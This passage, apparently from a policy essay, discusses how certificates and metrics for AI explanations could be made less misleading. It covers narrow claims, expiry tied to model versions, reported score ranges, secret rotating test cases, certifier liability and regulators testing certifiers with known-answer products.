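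Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data, which also mattered. They avoided most of the bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling in their number, though it was smaller when bad systems dominated the market. Even participants who saw both scores let an AI decide only about 58% of the time in a market with many bad systems, although the systems they chose were right 90% of the time.

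This is good evidence for publishing an incomplete measure early, but the experiment did not test the effect of Goodhart's law. The accuracy scores were true, and no seller could adjust a product to raise its score.

Insurers and public buyers have another reason not to wait. An insurer that covers banks against claims over misleading refusal letters has to set its prices whether or not researchers agree on a metric, and a city buying software to decide benefit claims has to compare bids. If each seller reports a different test, neither can compare products fairly. A common measure would let them do so, and they could later check whether products with better scores had led to fewer complaints.

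Such use could improve the standards by revealing how companies try to beat a test, which a committee can discuss for years without learning. De Almeida and colleagues cite Cihon and colleagues (2021) for the argument that certification can also encourage companies to improve their products. There is some support for this outside AI. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. But they note that publishing report cards on healthcare providers led some providers to select their patients differently, which can improve a provider's figures without improving its care.

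Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue for standard metrics for explanations. They point out that without metrics, an auditor has no basis for rejecting any explanation, however bad. They accept that no single metric can suit both hospitals and banks, so they propose combining common tests for qualities such as accuracy and stability with separate tests for each industry and the judgement of human experts. Sankarapu also helped develop DL-Backtrace, an explanation method the paper mentions favourably, so at least one of the two has a professional interest in the field.

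Their argument supports measuring explanations now better than it supports certifying them. They describe current metrics as fragmented and easy to manipulate, and mainly call for research into better ones. An insurer or a city could use published test results without a pass mark, and would probably learn more from them than from a seal. The best argument for a seal is that members of the public won't read a technical report, but they are also the people most likely to misunderstand the seal.

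### Making certificates less misleading

A certificate could avoid much of this misunderstanding by making a narrow claim. For the invented bank, "trustworthy AI" is too broad, and "explainable" could mean almost anything. A better certificate might read: "In a test with 190 first-time borrowers, after reading this letter, 60% could identify what would have got the applicant a loan, compared with 40% after reading an empty one." That is long for a label, but it specifies the audience and the task, and few readers would take it to mean that the bank's decisions are right.

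Short labels can easily mislead people even when they describe real requirements. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label, and only two understood its "fair user interaction" category as the designers intended. Some worried that a label could lead to "blind trust" in an AI if the label didn't cover how often the AI was right.

Certificates should also expire. The Digital Trust Label lasts for three years, with two audits in that period. This may be adequate for an organisation's data protection practices, but it is too long for an explanation of a program that the bank retrains every month. A certificate for explanations should name the version of the program that the certifier tested, and stop applying when the bank changes the program significantly. The certifier should also publish the date of its last check. TRUSTe was supposed to check its members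 every year, and visitors to their websites had no easy way to know when it had missed a check.

Publishing the test settings would make it harder for a company to pick the ones that favour its product, but it would also help companies adjust their products to the test. A certifier can reduce this problem by publishing the procedure and settings but keeping the individual test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

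Reporting a range is often more honest than reporting a single score. A certificate for DeepSeek-R1 that gave only the highest of Young's three faithfulness rates would be true but misleading. A certificate that said "75% to 95%, depending on how we judge the texts" would show buyers that they shouldn't rely on small differences between models. The range should include the results of all the reasonable methods the certifier tried, or a company could still leave out the worst one.

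Pfeuffer argues for labels with several grades because a buyer can't tell whether a product without a pass-or-fail label has failed or has never been tested. Grades would work best if every product had to carry one, so that companies couldn't hide a bad result by not applying. But grades are useful only if the test ranks products correctly. Some current tests can identify very bad explanations but can't reliably rank the better ones, so a certifier using them couldn't justify five grades.

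Testing the explanations alone is not enough for tools that help people make decisions. Experts in a study summarised by OwnYourAI wanted certifiers of medical AI to assess how well doctors and the AI perform together. Such a test could reveal the problem Jabbour and colleagues found, where clinicians followed biased models despite seeing heatmaps that should have warned them.

Certifiers also need a reason to be strict. Edelman suggests making them liable if they certify a company without taking reasonable care, and publishing complaints about the companies they certify. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, which is hard to reconcile with selling a seal meant to inspire trust. Liability would make certificates more expensive. It might also lead certifiers to make narrower claims, but that could be an advantage.

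Regulators could also test the certifiers. A regulator could build some products with explanations it knows are accurate and others with explanations it knows are false, submit them under invented company names, and count how many of each kind pass. Buyers need both pass rates to judge how much a certificate is worth. As with other known-answer tests, the results might not apply to more complicated products. But if a certifier passed 60% of the products with false explanations, buyers would have good reason to ignore its certificates.
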